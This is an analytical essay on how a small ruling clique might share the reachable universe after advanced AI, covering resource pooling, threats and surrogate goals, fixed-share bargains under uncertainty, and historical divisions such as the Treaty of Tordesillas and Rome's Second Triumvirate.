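With the preferences in Forethought's example, three rulers who pooled their resources for a shared good would each lose 99.7% of their utility, and ten rulers would each lose 99%. So they would use everything for their private wants. Owning more galaxies would not change this, because the proportional change in utility from pooling doesn't depend on how much each ruler has. Even if rulers valued the shared good almost as much as their private wants, pooling would multiply their utility by less than three in a group of three, and by less than ten in a group of ten.

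Forethought considers it quite plausible that people will value private wants a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones. To gain from this kind of cooperation, three rulers would have to value the shared good at least a third as much as their private wants, so they would need to care much more about others than a million people would. Concentrating power among a few people could therefore eliminate most of the gain, even if those people were no more selfish than anyone else.

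This conclusion depends on private wants being linear. If each person privately wanted only one galaxy and had a weak linear concern for the shared good, three rulers would keep three galaxies and spend the rest on the shared good without a deal, while a million people would keep a million galaxies first. Pooling also makes no difference to people's spending if they devote a fixed percentage of their resources to shared goods regardless of how much those resources achieve, as Forethought thinks people roughly do today.

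Rulers with unequal holdings would find it harder to agree to pool everything. A ruler with 60% of the stock would contribute all of it only if *m* were above 0.6, while the threshold for two others with 20% each would be 0.2. All three could still agree to contribute equal amounts, such as 20% of the stock each, if *m* were above a third.

Rulers may also prefer to pool only with those who share a more specific value. Suppose ten equal rulers all value flourishing civilisations at *m* = 0.15, and four of them value the spread of their religion at *m* = 0.5. Pooling among all ten would multiply each ruler's utility by 1.5, but the four believers can double theirs by pooling among themselves. The other six then have no reason to pool, because doing so would multiply their utility by only 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. The shared value also may not be good for anybody else. Forethought warns that people might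 pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively.

### Who pays for the shared good?

Each ruler would rather let the others contribute. If three rulers with *m* = 0.5 all contribute, each gets 1.5 times what private spending would give. If one keeps their galaxies while the other two contribute, that ruler gets 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the contributors get 1 each. The rulers could avoid this with an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. Requiring all three signatures removes the temptation to hold out, because anyone who refuses gets no shared good.

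A unanimous contract is difficult for a large group because one stubborn or mistaken person can block it. If the contract requires fewer signatures, people are again tempted to let others contribute. Forethought models a contract among 1,000 people with *m* = 0.01 that takes effect if 90% of them sign. Each person would gain about eight times what they contributed, but the contract has only about a 33% chance of taking effect. A small ruling clique could negotiate a unanimous deal much more easily but would have much less to gain from it.

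With advanced technology, a ruler might also avoid contributing by altering their own values so that they no longer care about the shared good. The others would then have no reason to include them in the deal. Among ten rulers with *m* = 0.2, full pooling doubles everyone's utility. If one ruler drops out, the other nine still gain by pooling. By that ruler's original values, keeping their own galaxies while the others contribute is worth 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. But if five drop out, the remaining five gain nothing by pooling, so the deal collapses.

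Forethought also considers an argument that even a single dictator might fund a shared good. A very large universe, or other universes, may contain many beings who make decisions in a similar way to the dictator. Under evidential decision theory, the dictator should treat funding the shared good as evidence that these beings will fund it too, and count that in favour of funding it. A dictator with *m* = 0.001 would then fund the shared good if, for every such being who shared the dictator's private wants, more than a thousand valued the shared good. The argument depends on a contested theory of rational choice and on how strongly the decisions are correlated.

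### When threats make everyone worse off

Rulers who care about what happens in one another's galaxies can gain from hybrid goods and shared values, but they are also easier to threaten. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so she can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If he cared only about what happened in his own territory, she could threaten him only with an attack.

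Suppose that A would lose a million galaxies by carrying out a threat, and that B would find the result as bad as losing a billion. A demands 500 million galaxies. If B hands them over, the exchange is zero-sum. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, both lose. Threats can therefore make dealings between linear rulers worse than zero-sum.

Once B has refused, backing down would save A a million galaxies, so B has reason to give in only if A has made backing down difficult. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill suggests that groups might use binding commitments or modify themselves so that they would follow through. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that extortion works best when the threatener can gain much more than they risk losing, and when carrying out the threat would hurt the target much more than the threatener. Both conditions hold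 in the example.

Threats can also change a bargain even if no one carries them out. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a model that Nash published in 1953, in which each side tries to get a better deal by choosing what it will do if talks fail. Suppose two linear rulers are dividing 20 billion galaxies and would get nothing without an agreement, so Nash's rule gives each 10 billion. A commits to an action that, if talks fail, will leave A worse off by the equivalent of one billion galaxies and B by the equivalent of four billion. The rule now gives A 11.5 billion galaxies and B 8.5 billion. If B makes the same threat in return, each gets 10 billion again, but failed talks would now leave both worse off by the equivalent of five billion galaxies than if neither had made a threat.

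The main danger is that both sides make incompatible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each commit to demanding 60% of a resource. If neither can immediately see what the other has done, both may commit before they find out. An AI could promise to back down if their demands conflict, but it might expect its rival to exploit that promise by demanding more.

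A few such failures could cause enormous losses. Suppose one galaxy filled with something B hates is as bad for B as 100 good galaxies are good. If rulers used just 0.5% of the stock to carry out threats of this kind, the harm would cancel everything B gained from owning half of the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value, if bad outcomes take far fewer resources to produce than good ones or matter more. They note that little has been written publicly about threats, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

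### Making threats less harmful

A ruler could commit never to give in to threats. If everyone believed this, no one would gain by threatening that ruler. But a rival who had already committed to carrying out a threat would then have to do it. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, also worries that others might punish a ruler for making this commitment, to discourage it. Rulers could instead agree on laws against threats, although MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would accept such a system or that it would last.

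Baumann proposes that AI systems adopt a surrogate goal, an additional goal that draws threats away from what matters. His example is preventing the creation of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. If an AI negotiator cared about the sphere as much as its owner cared about survival, a rival could threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the owner. The negotiator might still hand over resources, but if it refused, the rival would only make a harmless sphere. For this to work, the rival must believe that the negotiator has the new goal, and must find threats against that goal about as useful as threats against the original one.

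Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested the idea on language models using 101 scenarios in which someone threatened to burn their own money instead of spending it to harm the person the model represented. Simply instructing the models to treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat of harm worked poorly. Training the model on its own responses to ordinary threats worked much better, and so did using separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to that. The separate prompts also caused the fewest changes in the models' other behaviour. But the models could only give in or refuse, whereas a ruler's AI system would have many other ways to respond.

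Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In another example, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, parties bargain as before but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail. If two linear rulers would each lose 5% of the stock in a real war, simulating it instead would save them 10% in total, without their having to agree in advance on a fair division. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies computer programs that can read one another's code and renegotiate when their demands conflict. Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each can be sure of doing at least as well as if it had fully accepted the other side's demands.

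Less destructive conflict might encourage rulers to demand more, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. A ruler would therefore want evidence that the agreement would not raise a rival's demands. The rulers would also need a way to make the loser of a simulated war hand over real galaxies.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how an outsider could help. Suppose two rulers can each insist on their demands or yield. If only one insists, that ruler gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 3. If both insist, they fight and each ends up with −9. Every result except the fight is worth 6 in total. The rulers could promise that if both insist, they will divide the resources peacefully and pay an outsider 24 in total. Each would still end up with −9, so their reasons to insist or yield would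 stay the same. But nothing would be destroyed, and the outsider would pay them in advance for the chance of receiving the 24.

With outsiders willing to make such bets, safe improvements exist in almost every situation that isn't zero-sum. A clique that owned everything, however, might have trouble finding an outsider. A third ruler could make the bet, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that whoever makes it can't influence the dispute, and a third ruler would profit if the other two both refused to yield.

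## When would rulers accept fixed shares?

A fixed share is a percentage of all future resources, agreed in advance, that doesn't change if power later shifts. A ruler who accepts one gives up the chance of taking everything in return for protection against losing everything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* works through this exchange for the United States and China, and the same arithmetic applies to two rulers.

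### A stock of 10,000 units

Each power controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will end up with 1. Both agree that the United States has probability *p* of winning. Both have logarithmic utility, which Forethought measures in base 10, so 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0.

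The expected utility of the contest is therefore 4*p* for the United States and 4(1 − *p*) for China. Their certainty equivalents are

10<sup>4*p*</sup> and 10<sup>4(1 − *p*)</sup> units.

At even odds, the contest is worth 10² = 100 units to each side. A deal divides 10,000 units, and the two sides together need only 200 of them to be as well off as they would be without it. Forethought calls the other 9,800 units the surplus and interprets it as the most that the two sides together would give up to secure a deal. An equal split gives each side 5,000 units, 50 times what the contest is worth to either.

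The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided, because the favourite asks for more.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 39.8% | 0.03% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 63.1% | 0.02% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 0.01% | 8.8% |

Some deal is always better for both sides than the contest. An equal split is better for both only while the favourite's chance of winning is below about 92%, because above that a favourite with logarithmic utility would rather compete than accept half.

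If the 10,000 units represent the 20 billion reachable galaxies, each unit is two million galaxies, so the loser keeps far more than the single galaxy of the earlier contest. If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner took 9,000, each ruler would value an even gamble as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, and the surplus would be 4,000 units.

Forethought also assumes that one side is certain to win outright, but the result doesn't depend much on that assumption. Adding a 20% chance of a stand-off that leaves each side with half would raise the value of an even contest from 100 units to only 219. The rulers don't have to agree about the odds either. If two logarithmic rulers each put their own chance of winning at 90%, each would still accept anything above 3,981 units, so both would accept an equal split.

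### The cost of waiting

Forethought argues that if rulers wait to learn more about who is likely to win, they reduce the expected surplus, whatever the odds are now. If both sides have already taken account of everything they know, the average of the possible future odds must equal today's odds. But because of the shape of the surplus formula, a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equally large move towards them increases it.

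Suppose ruler A currently has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news will change that to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units today. It will rise to 9,353 if A's chance falls to 70% and drop to 6,016 if it rises to 90%, so the average after the news is 7,685. If A's chance were 50% today, news that moved it to either 10% or 90% would cut the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016.

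The ruler who is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose that whenever the rulers sign, each gets their certainty equivalent plus half of the surplus that exists at that time. If they sign today, A gets 5,789 units and B gets 4,211. If they sign next year, A gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble that A values as much as a guaranteed 6,091, while B values waiting at only 3,759. Forethought argues that the ruler who is behind can offer better terms for signing now. In this example, both rulers prefer any immediate deal that gives A between 6,091 and 6,241 units to waiting.

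That range is just 1.5% of the stock, and it exists only because both rulers dislike uncertainty about next year's terms. The rulers would also have to find it while disagreeing about almost everything else. If A overestimated its prospects even slightly, or B underestimated what A would accept, they could easily wait another year.

### When both rulers value every unit equally

The two powers Forethought considers have diminishing returns to resources. If both rulers have linear preferences instead, they have much less reason to make a deal. The next table gives figures that are not from Forethought but were calculated by applying its method to even odds and other kinds of ruler.

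| Rulers | What the contest is worth to each | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both logarithmic | 100 | 9,800 |
| Both linear, contest costs nothing | 5,000.5 | none |
| Both linear, contest burns 20% of the prize | 4,000.5 | 1,999 |
| One linear, one logarithmic | 5,000.5 and 100 | 4,899.5 |

A ruler with linear utility values an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit at the average, 5,000.5 units. Two such rulers together require 10,001 units, but a deal has only 10,000 to divide, so no fixed shares would satisfy both. The extra unit arises because, in the model, the loser keeps 1 unit while the winner gets 10,000.

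If the contest destroys 20% of the prize, the winner gets only 8,000 units. Each ruler then values the contest at 4,000.5, and the surplus comes from avoiding the destruction caused by fighting, as in the earlier model of war. A risk of shared ruin also creates a surplus. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests that two leading nations might agree to split the economic gains from artificial general intelligence instead of racing to build it, since racing could make the technology less safe. If the race had a 10% chance of leaving both rulers with nothing, calling it off would give two linear rulers a surplus of about 1,000 units.

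News about who is ahead changes the terms that linear rulers will accept, but not the size of this surplus. In an example from *The puzzle of war*, the prize is worth 10 million gold pieces, each side would spend 2 million on fighting, and the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning. The stronger side needs at least 4 million from a deal and the weaker side at least 2 million, which leaves 4 million over. If the stronger side's chance rose to 70%, it would need 5 million and the weaker side only 1 million, again leaving 4 million.

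Linear rulers do lose by waiting if they spend the time preparing to fight. Suppose the 20% that the contest uses up is spent on weapons at a steady rate over ten years. After five years, half of it is gone and a deal can save only the rest, so the surplus has fallen from 1,999 units to 999. Linear rulers should therefore sign before they start arming, while logarithmic rulers should sign before they learn who is likely to win.

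It also takes less overconfidence to make linear rulers reject an equal split. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, the split suits both only if neither puts their own chance of winning above 62%. For logarithmic rulers, the limit is 92% even if fighting would destroy nothing.

### One linear ruler and one logarithmic ruler

When a linear ruler faces a logarithmic one at even odds, the linear ruler would prefer the contest to any share below half of the stock, while the logarithmic ruler would accept as little as 1%. Both would therefore accept any split that gives the linear ruler between 50% and 99%. The Nash bargaining solution would give the logarithmic ruler about 14%.

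| Linear ruler's chance of winning | Least the linear ruler accepts | Least the logarithmic ruler accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 39.8% | 50.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.03% | 10% |

The surplus is largest when the logarithmic ruler has about a 76% chance of winning. That ruler has a lot to lose, so it will accept a share much smaller than its chance of winning, while the linear ruler asks for a share in proportion to its own small chance.

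Both rulers would accept an equal split only if the linear one has less than an even chance of winning. A linear ruler with a 60% chance of winning will refuse anything below 60% of the stock, whereas a logarithmic ruler with the same chance would accept 2.5%. Equal shares are therefore harder to agree on if the ruler most willing to gamble is also the strongest. This is likely if coups with poor odds attract people with linear wants.

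### Why rulers may be cheaper to satisfy early

Most rulers' preferences might be neither purely linear nor purely logarithmic. Some rulers might turn to a linear want once they had met more urgent ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that the timing of a bargain matters for these rulers. The 10,000-unit model can show how much timing changes the surplus when both rulers have such preferences.

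Suppose both rulers have preferences of this kind, and that the linear want takes over at 1,000 units. If the odds are even and the loser keeps one unit, each ruler values the contest as much as a guaranteed 2,046 units. Together they need only 4,092 units to accept fixed shares, which leaves a surplus of 5,908.

Now suppose each ruler has already secured 1,000 units that no rival can take, and they are contesting the other 8,000. The loser would keep 1,000 units and the winner would have 9,000. Each ruler values this contest at 5,000 units, so the surplus is zero. Even the loser could meet the more urgent wants, so only the linear want is at stake.

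A treaty that guaranteed each of these rulers 1,000 units would therefore give them as much expected utility as an equal split of everything, if the contest for the remaining 8,000 wasted nothing. This makes a guaranteed minimum attractive as a first agreement, since each side gives up little to get it. But once they had it, their only reason to agree on the rest would be to avoid the waste of fighting. Rulers who hoped to divide the whole stock by agreement might do better to negotiate the minimum and the remainder together.

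Rulers with purely logarithmic preferences would still gain from fixed shares. With 1,000 units safe, each would value the contest for the rest at 3,000 units, leaving a surplus of 4,000. Whether this gain disappears completely depends on whether the rulers also have a linear want that takes over once they are safe.

### Signing before they know what they want

The main objection to early deals is that people would make permanent decisions before they understood them. Forethought distinguishes two kinds of regret. A homeowner whose house never burns down has lost money on insurance, but buying it was sensible. Someone who sold their share of the future for little because they had never considered what they might do with it made a mistake, even given what they could have known then. Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of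 the national wealth. Hyperinflation was making people poor, few understood shares, and most sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

A ruler with superintelligent advisers would probably understand the price of a galaxy better than those citizens understood their vouchers. But the ruler could not learn from good advice about prices what they would come to value after a few centuries of thought.

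Suppose a ruler with logarithmic utility has an even chance of winning the contest. The ruler agrees to a fixed share of 101 units, slightly more than the contest is worth to them, and the rival gets the other 9,899. If the ruler comes to value every unit equally after long reflection, they will judge that the contest was worth 5,000.5 units, almost fifty times what they accepted. Had they agreed to half of the stock instead, they would judge the deal only half a unit worse than the contest.

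The same is true at other odds if each ruler's share roughly matches its chance of winning. A ruler with a 90% chance who takes 90% of the stock does about as well as it could expect to do in the contest if its preferences are linear, and far better if they are logarithmic. A ruler who doesn't know which kind of preferences it will end up with should therefore be wary of accepting a share well below its chance of winning, even if that share looks like plenty today. Refusing every deal would be no safer, because a linear ruler who chose the contest, lost, and later came to have diminishing returns would regret it far more than one who had settled for too little.

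Forethought proposes several safeguards for early deals in general, some of which would suit rulers better than others. For example, testing whether the parties understand what they are signing would do little to restrain rulers with good advisers.

Forethought suggests that society might bar people from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Rulers could do something similar by agreeing only that the winner will leave the loser 10% of the stock. For a ruler with logarithmic utility, this raises the value of an even contest from 100 units to 3,000, which is 87% of the utility gain from a guaranteed half. The contest would still decide most of the stock, however, and the rulers would still lose resources fighting it.

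The parties could agree to let a future AI model void the contract if it finds that the terms were badly conceived when they were agreed. It would be difficult to tell a real mistake from a loser's regret or a winner's wish to escape. A ruler with logarithmic utility could tolerate a fairly high risk of cancellation. If an equal split had a 10% chance of reverting to an even contest, it would still be worth 3,381 units to each ruler, and with a 50% chance it would be worth 707.

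Rulers could first agree for a limited time, dividing only the resources that will be useful in the next 20 years. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. The treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But if one side has become stronger by the time the first deal expires, the new terms will favor it, and much of the benefit of agreeing under uncertainty will be lost. Both sides may also race to gain strength before talks reopen, which could undo the first deal early.

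### Betting on the results of reflection

Uncertainty about values can be a reason to sign early. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben are both risk-neutral, and each expects to have 50 units of resources. One moral theory, which has a 10% chance of turning out to be correct, implies that resources can do 100 times as much good as they otherwise could. Ava cares only about how much good her resources do, while Ben values resources equally whichever moral theory is correct.

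Before anyone knows whether the theory is correct, Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if it is, and Ava promises Ben 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4. Ava's expected utility rises from 545 to 1,039.6, because she would have 100 units in the case where she has most use for them. Both rulers' utilities are linear in resources and they agree on the probabilities, so even risk-neutral rulers can gain from such a trade.

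The gain is limited by how much the other side owns. Ava can at most double her holdings by buying everything Ben has, however important the moral theory is to her. If she made the same deal with four people like Ben, her expected utility would be about 4.6 times its starting level. In a very large market, the limit is about nine times the starting level, according to Forethought's formula. A ruling clique is a small market, so its members could gain only modestly from such bets.

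The rulers would also need a way to decide which moral theory was correct. Forethought suggests that the parties agree in advance on the wording of a question, then put it to a future AI model that has passed tests of fairness and rigour. If the model reached no conclusion, the deal would lapse. Rulers might struggle to agree on a model, since each would worry that another had influenced its training.

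### Who is missing from the agreement?

Forethought compares early deals with the "veil of ignorance", the idea that people would choose fair arrangements if they didn't know what position they would occupy. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people who knew nothing about their own position and maximised their expected utility would choose arrangements with the greatest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Two rulers who don't know which of them will win are in a slightly similar situation. Once they know, the terms of a deal are likely to depend on who can threaten whom.

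The comparison is limited when the parties are a ruling clique. The rulers know that they are rulers, even if they don't know which of them will win, so their uncertainty gives them no reason to include the billions of people outside the group. Forethought argues for voluntary deals in general on the grounds that they improve the prospects of everyone involved and hurt nobody else. A treaty that divided the reachable universe among five people would easily satisfy the first condition, but whether it satisfied the second would depend on what everyone else would otherwise have had.

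Forethought also argues that a future with two centres of power is better than one with a single ruler, because people could compare the two systems and the two could trade. This gives outsiders a reason to prefer a division to a contest if those are the only options, but a much weaker reason to prefer a division among rulers to an arrangement that includes more people.

### Dividing the undiscovered world

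Spain and Portugal once agreed on how to divide lands, including those they had not yet found. When Christopher Columbus returned in 1493 from his first voyage for the Spanish crown of Castile, the Portuguese king cited an earlier treaty to claim the islands Columbus had found. A papal decree then gave Castile everything beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands. Portugal objected and negotiated directly with Spain. *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Lands to the east would belong to Portugal and lands to the west to Spain, including any their ships found later.

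The treaty was meant to prevent races for land as well as wars. Neither crown could send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If a ship found land on the wrong side, its crown had to surrender the land immediately. The parties also asked the Pope to censure anyone who violated the agreement.

Their situation resembled Forethought's model in some ways. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, Spain had the potential riches of the Americas and Portugal had the stronger navy, so neither could be sure of winning a struggle for everything. The Americas had little proven wealth in 1494, and land that nobody had yet valued was easier to concede. But Portugal cared most about protecting its route around Africa to India, while Spain cared most about the islands Columbus had reached. Some of their gain came from each getting the places it valued more, and two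 rulers who regarded all galaxies as alike could not gain in this way. The two sides may also not have been equally ignorant, since some historians think the Portuguese already suspected Brazil was there.

The rule was also less exact than it looked. The treaty did not specify the length of a league or which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from, and the joint voyage that was supposed to settle the matter never took place. Portuguese settlers later expanded far beyond the line in Brazil, and Spain did not resist them.

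The most serious dispute was over the Moluccas, then the only source of cloves, which Portuguese ships reached in 1512. Spain argued that the line continued around the far side of the globe and that the islands were on the Spanish half. In 1529 the two crowns drew a second line in the Pacific, and Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim. Spain later colonised the Philippines, which were on the Portuguese side of the new line, expecting that Portugal would not object because the islands had no spices.

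Spain and Portugal formally replaced the Tordesillas line in 1750, after 256 years, although they had shared a king for 60 of those years. Countries that had not signed paid it little attention. Francis I of France asked to see the clause in Adam's will that denied him a share of the world, and the Dutch later took the Moluccas by force. The people already living in the divided lands had no part in the negotiations and did not recognise the result.

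A line is not quite a fixed share, because each crown kept whatever happened to be on its side and one of them could have ended up with an empty ocean. Rulers with logarithmic utility who knew equally little about what they were dividing would do better to agree on a percentage of whatever they found, since they would then share the risk of finding little.

### Dividing Rome

The Second Triumvirate, the alliance of three generals who took control of Rome in 43 BC, is closer to a ruling clique. In *Civil Wars*, Appian describes how Antony, Octavian and Lepidus met on a small island in a river. Antony and Octavian had each stationed five legions, on opposite banks. After two days of talks, the three gave themselves supreme office for five years and divided the western provinces. Antony took most of Gaul, Lepidus took the rest of Gaul and Spain, and Octavian took Africa, Sardinia and Sicily.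 They left the lands beyond the Adriatic undivided because their enemies Brutus and Cassius still held them.

Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History* that the triumvirs swore to the terms, but that they aimed to secure the strongest provinces while appearing not to want the whole empire. His account of their motives is weak evidence because he wrote more than two centuries later and knew the outcome.

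The first division lasted about a year. After Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius in 42 BC, they divided the provinces again at the expense of Lepidus, who had not shared in the victory. This time, Cassius Dio reports, they put the terms in writing, sealed them and exchanged copies, so that either could prove a breach. A breach still followed in 40 BC, when Antony's commander in Gaul died and Octavian took over his army and the province, according to *Civil Wars*.

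Their soldiers pressed them to make peace, and they agreed on a third division in the same year. Appian says they drew a line through Scodra, a city on the eastern side of the Adriatic, and gave everything east of it to Antony and everything west of it to Octavian. Lepidus kept Africa. This settlement lasted longest, but in 36 BC Octavian forced Lepidus out and took his territory.

The remaining two then quarrelled over what each had gained since. Antony demanded half of the lands and troops that Octavian had taken from Lepidus and from Sextus Pompeius, a rival who had held Sicily. According to Cassius Dio, Octavian complained that Antony held Egypt and other countries he had not drawn by lot, and demanded half of Antony's spoils. Plutarch adds in *Life of Antony* that Octavian offered to share what he had won in war once Antony shared Armenia. By then their legal powers, renewed once, had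 expired. Octavian defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC and was sole ruler within a year.

Dio's explanation is that two or three equals who have won control of such vast interests seldom agree, and that these rulers began competing for whatever they had gained together. This fits the idea that rulers are easier to satisfy before they are rich, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that they cooperated while they had a common enemy and stopped when they had beaten him.

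Tordesillas and the triumvirate differ in too many ways to show whether the treaty lasted because it covered lands not yet discovered, or whether the triumvirs fought because they had no settled rule for new gains. The triumvirs' demands for half of each other's winnings do suggest that a fixed share of all future conquests would have removed one pretext for war. But Spain and Portugal had separate homelands and expanded in opposite directions across an ocean, while the triumvirs recruited soldiers in the same country and any of them could march on the others. Portugal would probably not have gone to war over Columbus's islands even without the treaty, so the treaty may have prevented less than its long life suggests. Two famous examples also cannot show how often such divisions hold.

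## What other division rules have been proposed?

A fixed share protects a ruler against later shifts in power, but the rulers still have to choose the percentages. Several writers have proposed rules for dividing the stock, mostly among rival value systems or everyone alive. Three imaginary rulers illustrate how these rules would work in a clique. The linear ruler has a 60% chance of winning a contest for the whole stock. The saturated ruler has a 35% chance but has no use for more than 20 million galaxies. The weak ruler has logarithmic utility and a 5% chance.

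If the contest used up a tenth of the stock and left each loser with one galaxy, it would be worth 10.8 billion galaxies to the linear ruler, 7 million to the saturated ruler and about three to the weak ruler. Each ruler would prefer any rule that gave them more than that over the contest.

### Shares in proportion to power

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers a race between value systems to control the first advanced AI, and suggests that each side's share should roughly match its chance of winning. He compares this to valuing a startup, whose price reflects expected growth as well as current size. A side that expects to grow should not settle too early, but holding out is also risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later its stock market value was lower than that. Tomasik accepts that the rule amounts to "might makes right"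 and sees no way to avoid this.

The three rulers would receive 12 billion, 7 billion and 1 billion galaxies, and all would do better than in the contest. The linear ruler would gain only because the contest is wasteful. The saturated ruler would receive 350 times as many galaxies as they could use.

When the sides can give up things they care little about, proportional shares are only a starting point. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side scores the outcome from 0 to 100. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so without a deal the two sides expect scores of 80 and 20. But they care about different things, so the welfarists could, for example, leave alone the large animals that ecologists value most. If the welfarists score *w* under a compromise, the ecologists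 can still score 100 − *w*²/100. The Nash bargaining solution is then about 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists, so the weaker side gains more from the deal.

A weak party may also be able to offer something its rival values. In another of Tomasik's examples, an AI that wants paperclips has twice the power of one that wants staples, so proportional shares would be two-thirds and one-third. Suppose staples can be built with paperclips inside them, so each unit of resources spent on staples can also produce a quarter of a unit's worth of paperclips. If the staple-maker receives 40% of the resources and includes the paperclips, its rival gets the equivalent of 60% + 10% = 70%. Both do better than under proportional shares.

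The rule needs an agreed estimate of each side's chances, which may be hard to get. Tomasik points out that two evenly matched bull seals could divide a harem of 100 cows without risking injury, yet animals often fight. Judging the odds may be harder than fighting to find out. Alliances also complicate the estimate. If the saturated and weak rulers together would have a 50% chance of winning, they would have reason to reject shares that add up to 40%.

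A worse problem is that rulers who know in advance that power will determine their shares will build up their power. In the simplest contest model, two rulers with linear utility who receive shares in proportion to their spending will together spend resources worth half the prize, even without fighting. The rule would avoid this waste only if it used a measure of power from before anyone expected power to affect the shares.

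### Division by distance

*Stratified Utopia* proposes giving resources near Earth to "mundane" values and distant resources to "exotic" ones. Mundane values include raising children and enjoying weekends with friends, which need only human-scale resources and familiar places. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, can use any amount of matter anywhere. In the essay, the result is a series of shells. The innermost shell is a world like ours without extreme poverty. The shells farther out contain people who live for centuries, then virtual worlds, and finally matter arranged in ways that might contain no recognisable person.

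A small model shows why both sides might agree. Let *x* be the proportion of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the proportion of distant resources. The two utilities are

mundane: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

exotic: *x* + 100*y*.

Each side has a utility of 50.5 if it gets half of everything, but 100 if the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give the second division. An autocrat who held both kinds of values would choose it too, without having to bargain.

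"Nearby" could cover a very large region. If galaxies are evenly spread, the 20 million that would satisfy the saturated ruler fill a sphere with a radius of 1.65 billion light years, a tenth of the distance to the edge of the reachable universe. The linear ruler would still get 99.9% of the galaxies and would gladly accept. The saturated ruler would lose nothing, but its territory would be surrounded by that of a ruler with 999 times as many resources.

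The weak ruler's position is less clear, because logarithmic wants are neither easily satisfied nor unlimited in the way the essay describes. Such a ruler would have reason to claim exotic values, since the rule gives far more to rulers who have them. The rule also doesn't specify how two linear rulers should divide the distant galaxies.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such a future at about 5%. It multiplies the chances of four conditions: that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that both kinds of values have similar influence (50%), that their holders still want different resources when the division happens (45%), and that the division lasts (30%).

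The third condition could fail in several ways. A ruler with ordinary wants might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI might then pursue distant galaxies. Rulers might also want more galaxies than their rivals for status. But the essay argues that people show off expensive possessions rather than heavy ones, so scarce land near Earth would bring more prestige than a remote galaxy. That would protect the distant galaxies, but it would make rulers compete for Earth instead. Some nearby places are already in dispute. The essay's example is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people want to rebuild the Jewish temple and others want to preserve the Al-Aqsa Mosque, and offering either side any number of distant galaxies would not settle the dispute.

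### Auctions and the price of a galaxy

An auction would let the rulers settle the division by bidding. The world's total wealth gives a rough idea of the price. All assets together are worth about $500 trillion, so if the 20 billion reachable galaxies sold for that much in total, each would cost $25,000. The price would be $13,000 if we counted only the $260 trillion of assets that investors can easily buy and sell.

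At the other extreme, if all the galaxies sold for less than about 1% of the world's assets, or $250 each, the sale might not last. Whoever held power a thousand years later could call it unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyers' probes. A plausible range is therefore $250 to $25,000 a galaxy. These are amounts to invest today rather than prices on the day of the auction. Average wealth is about $60,000 a person, enough for two or three galaxies even at the top of the range.

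This assumes that today's investments keep their share of the world's wealth until the auction. They might not if most people couldn't invest at average rates of return, or if new technology made existing factories and companies almost worthless. The price also depends on how buyers value distance. Some might pay nearly as much for a galaxy ten billion light years away as for one five million light years away, while others would pay nothing for either. Many galaxies are close enough for a probe to reach but too far away for it to return, which makes them less useful to anyone who wants to stay in touch.

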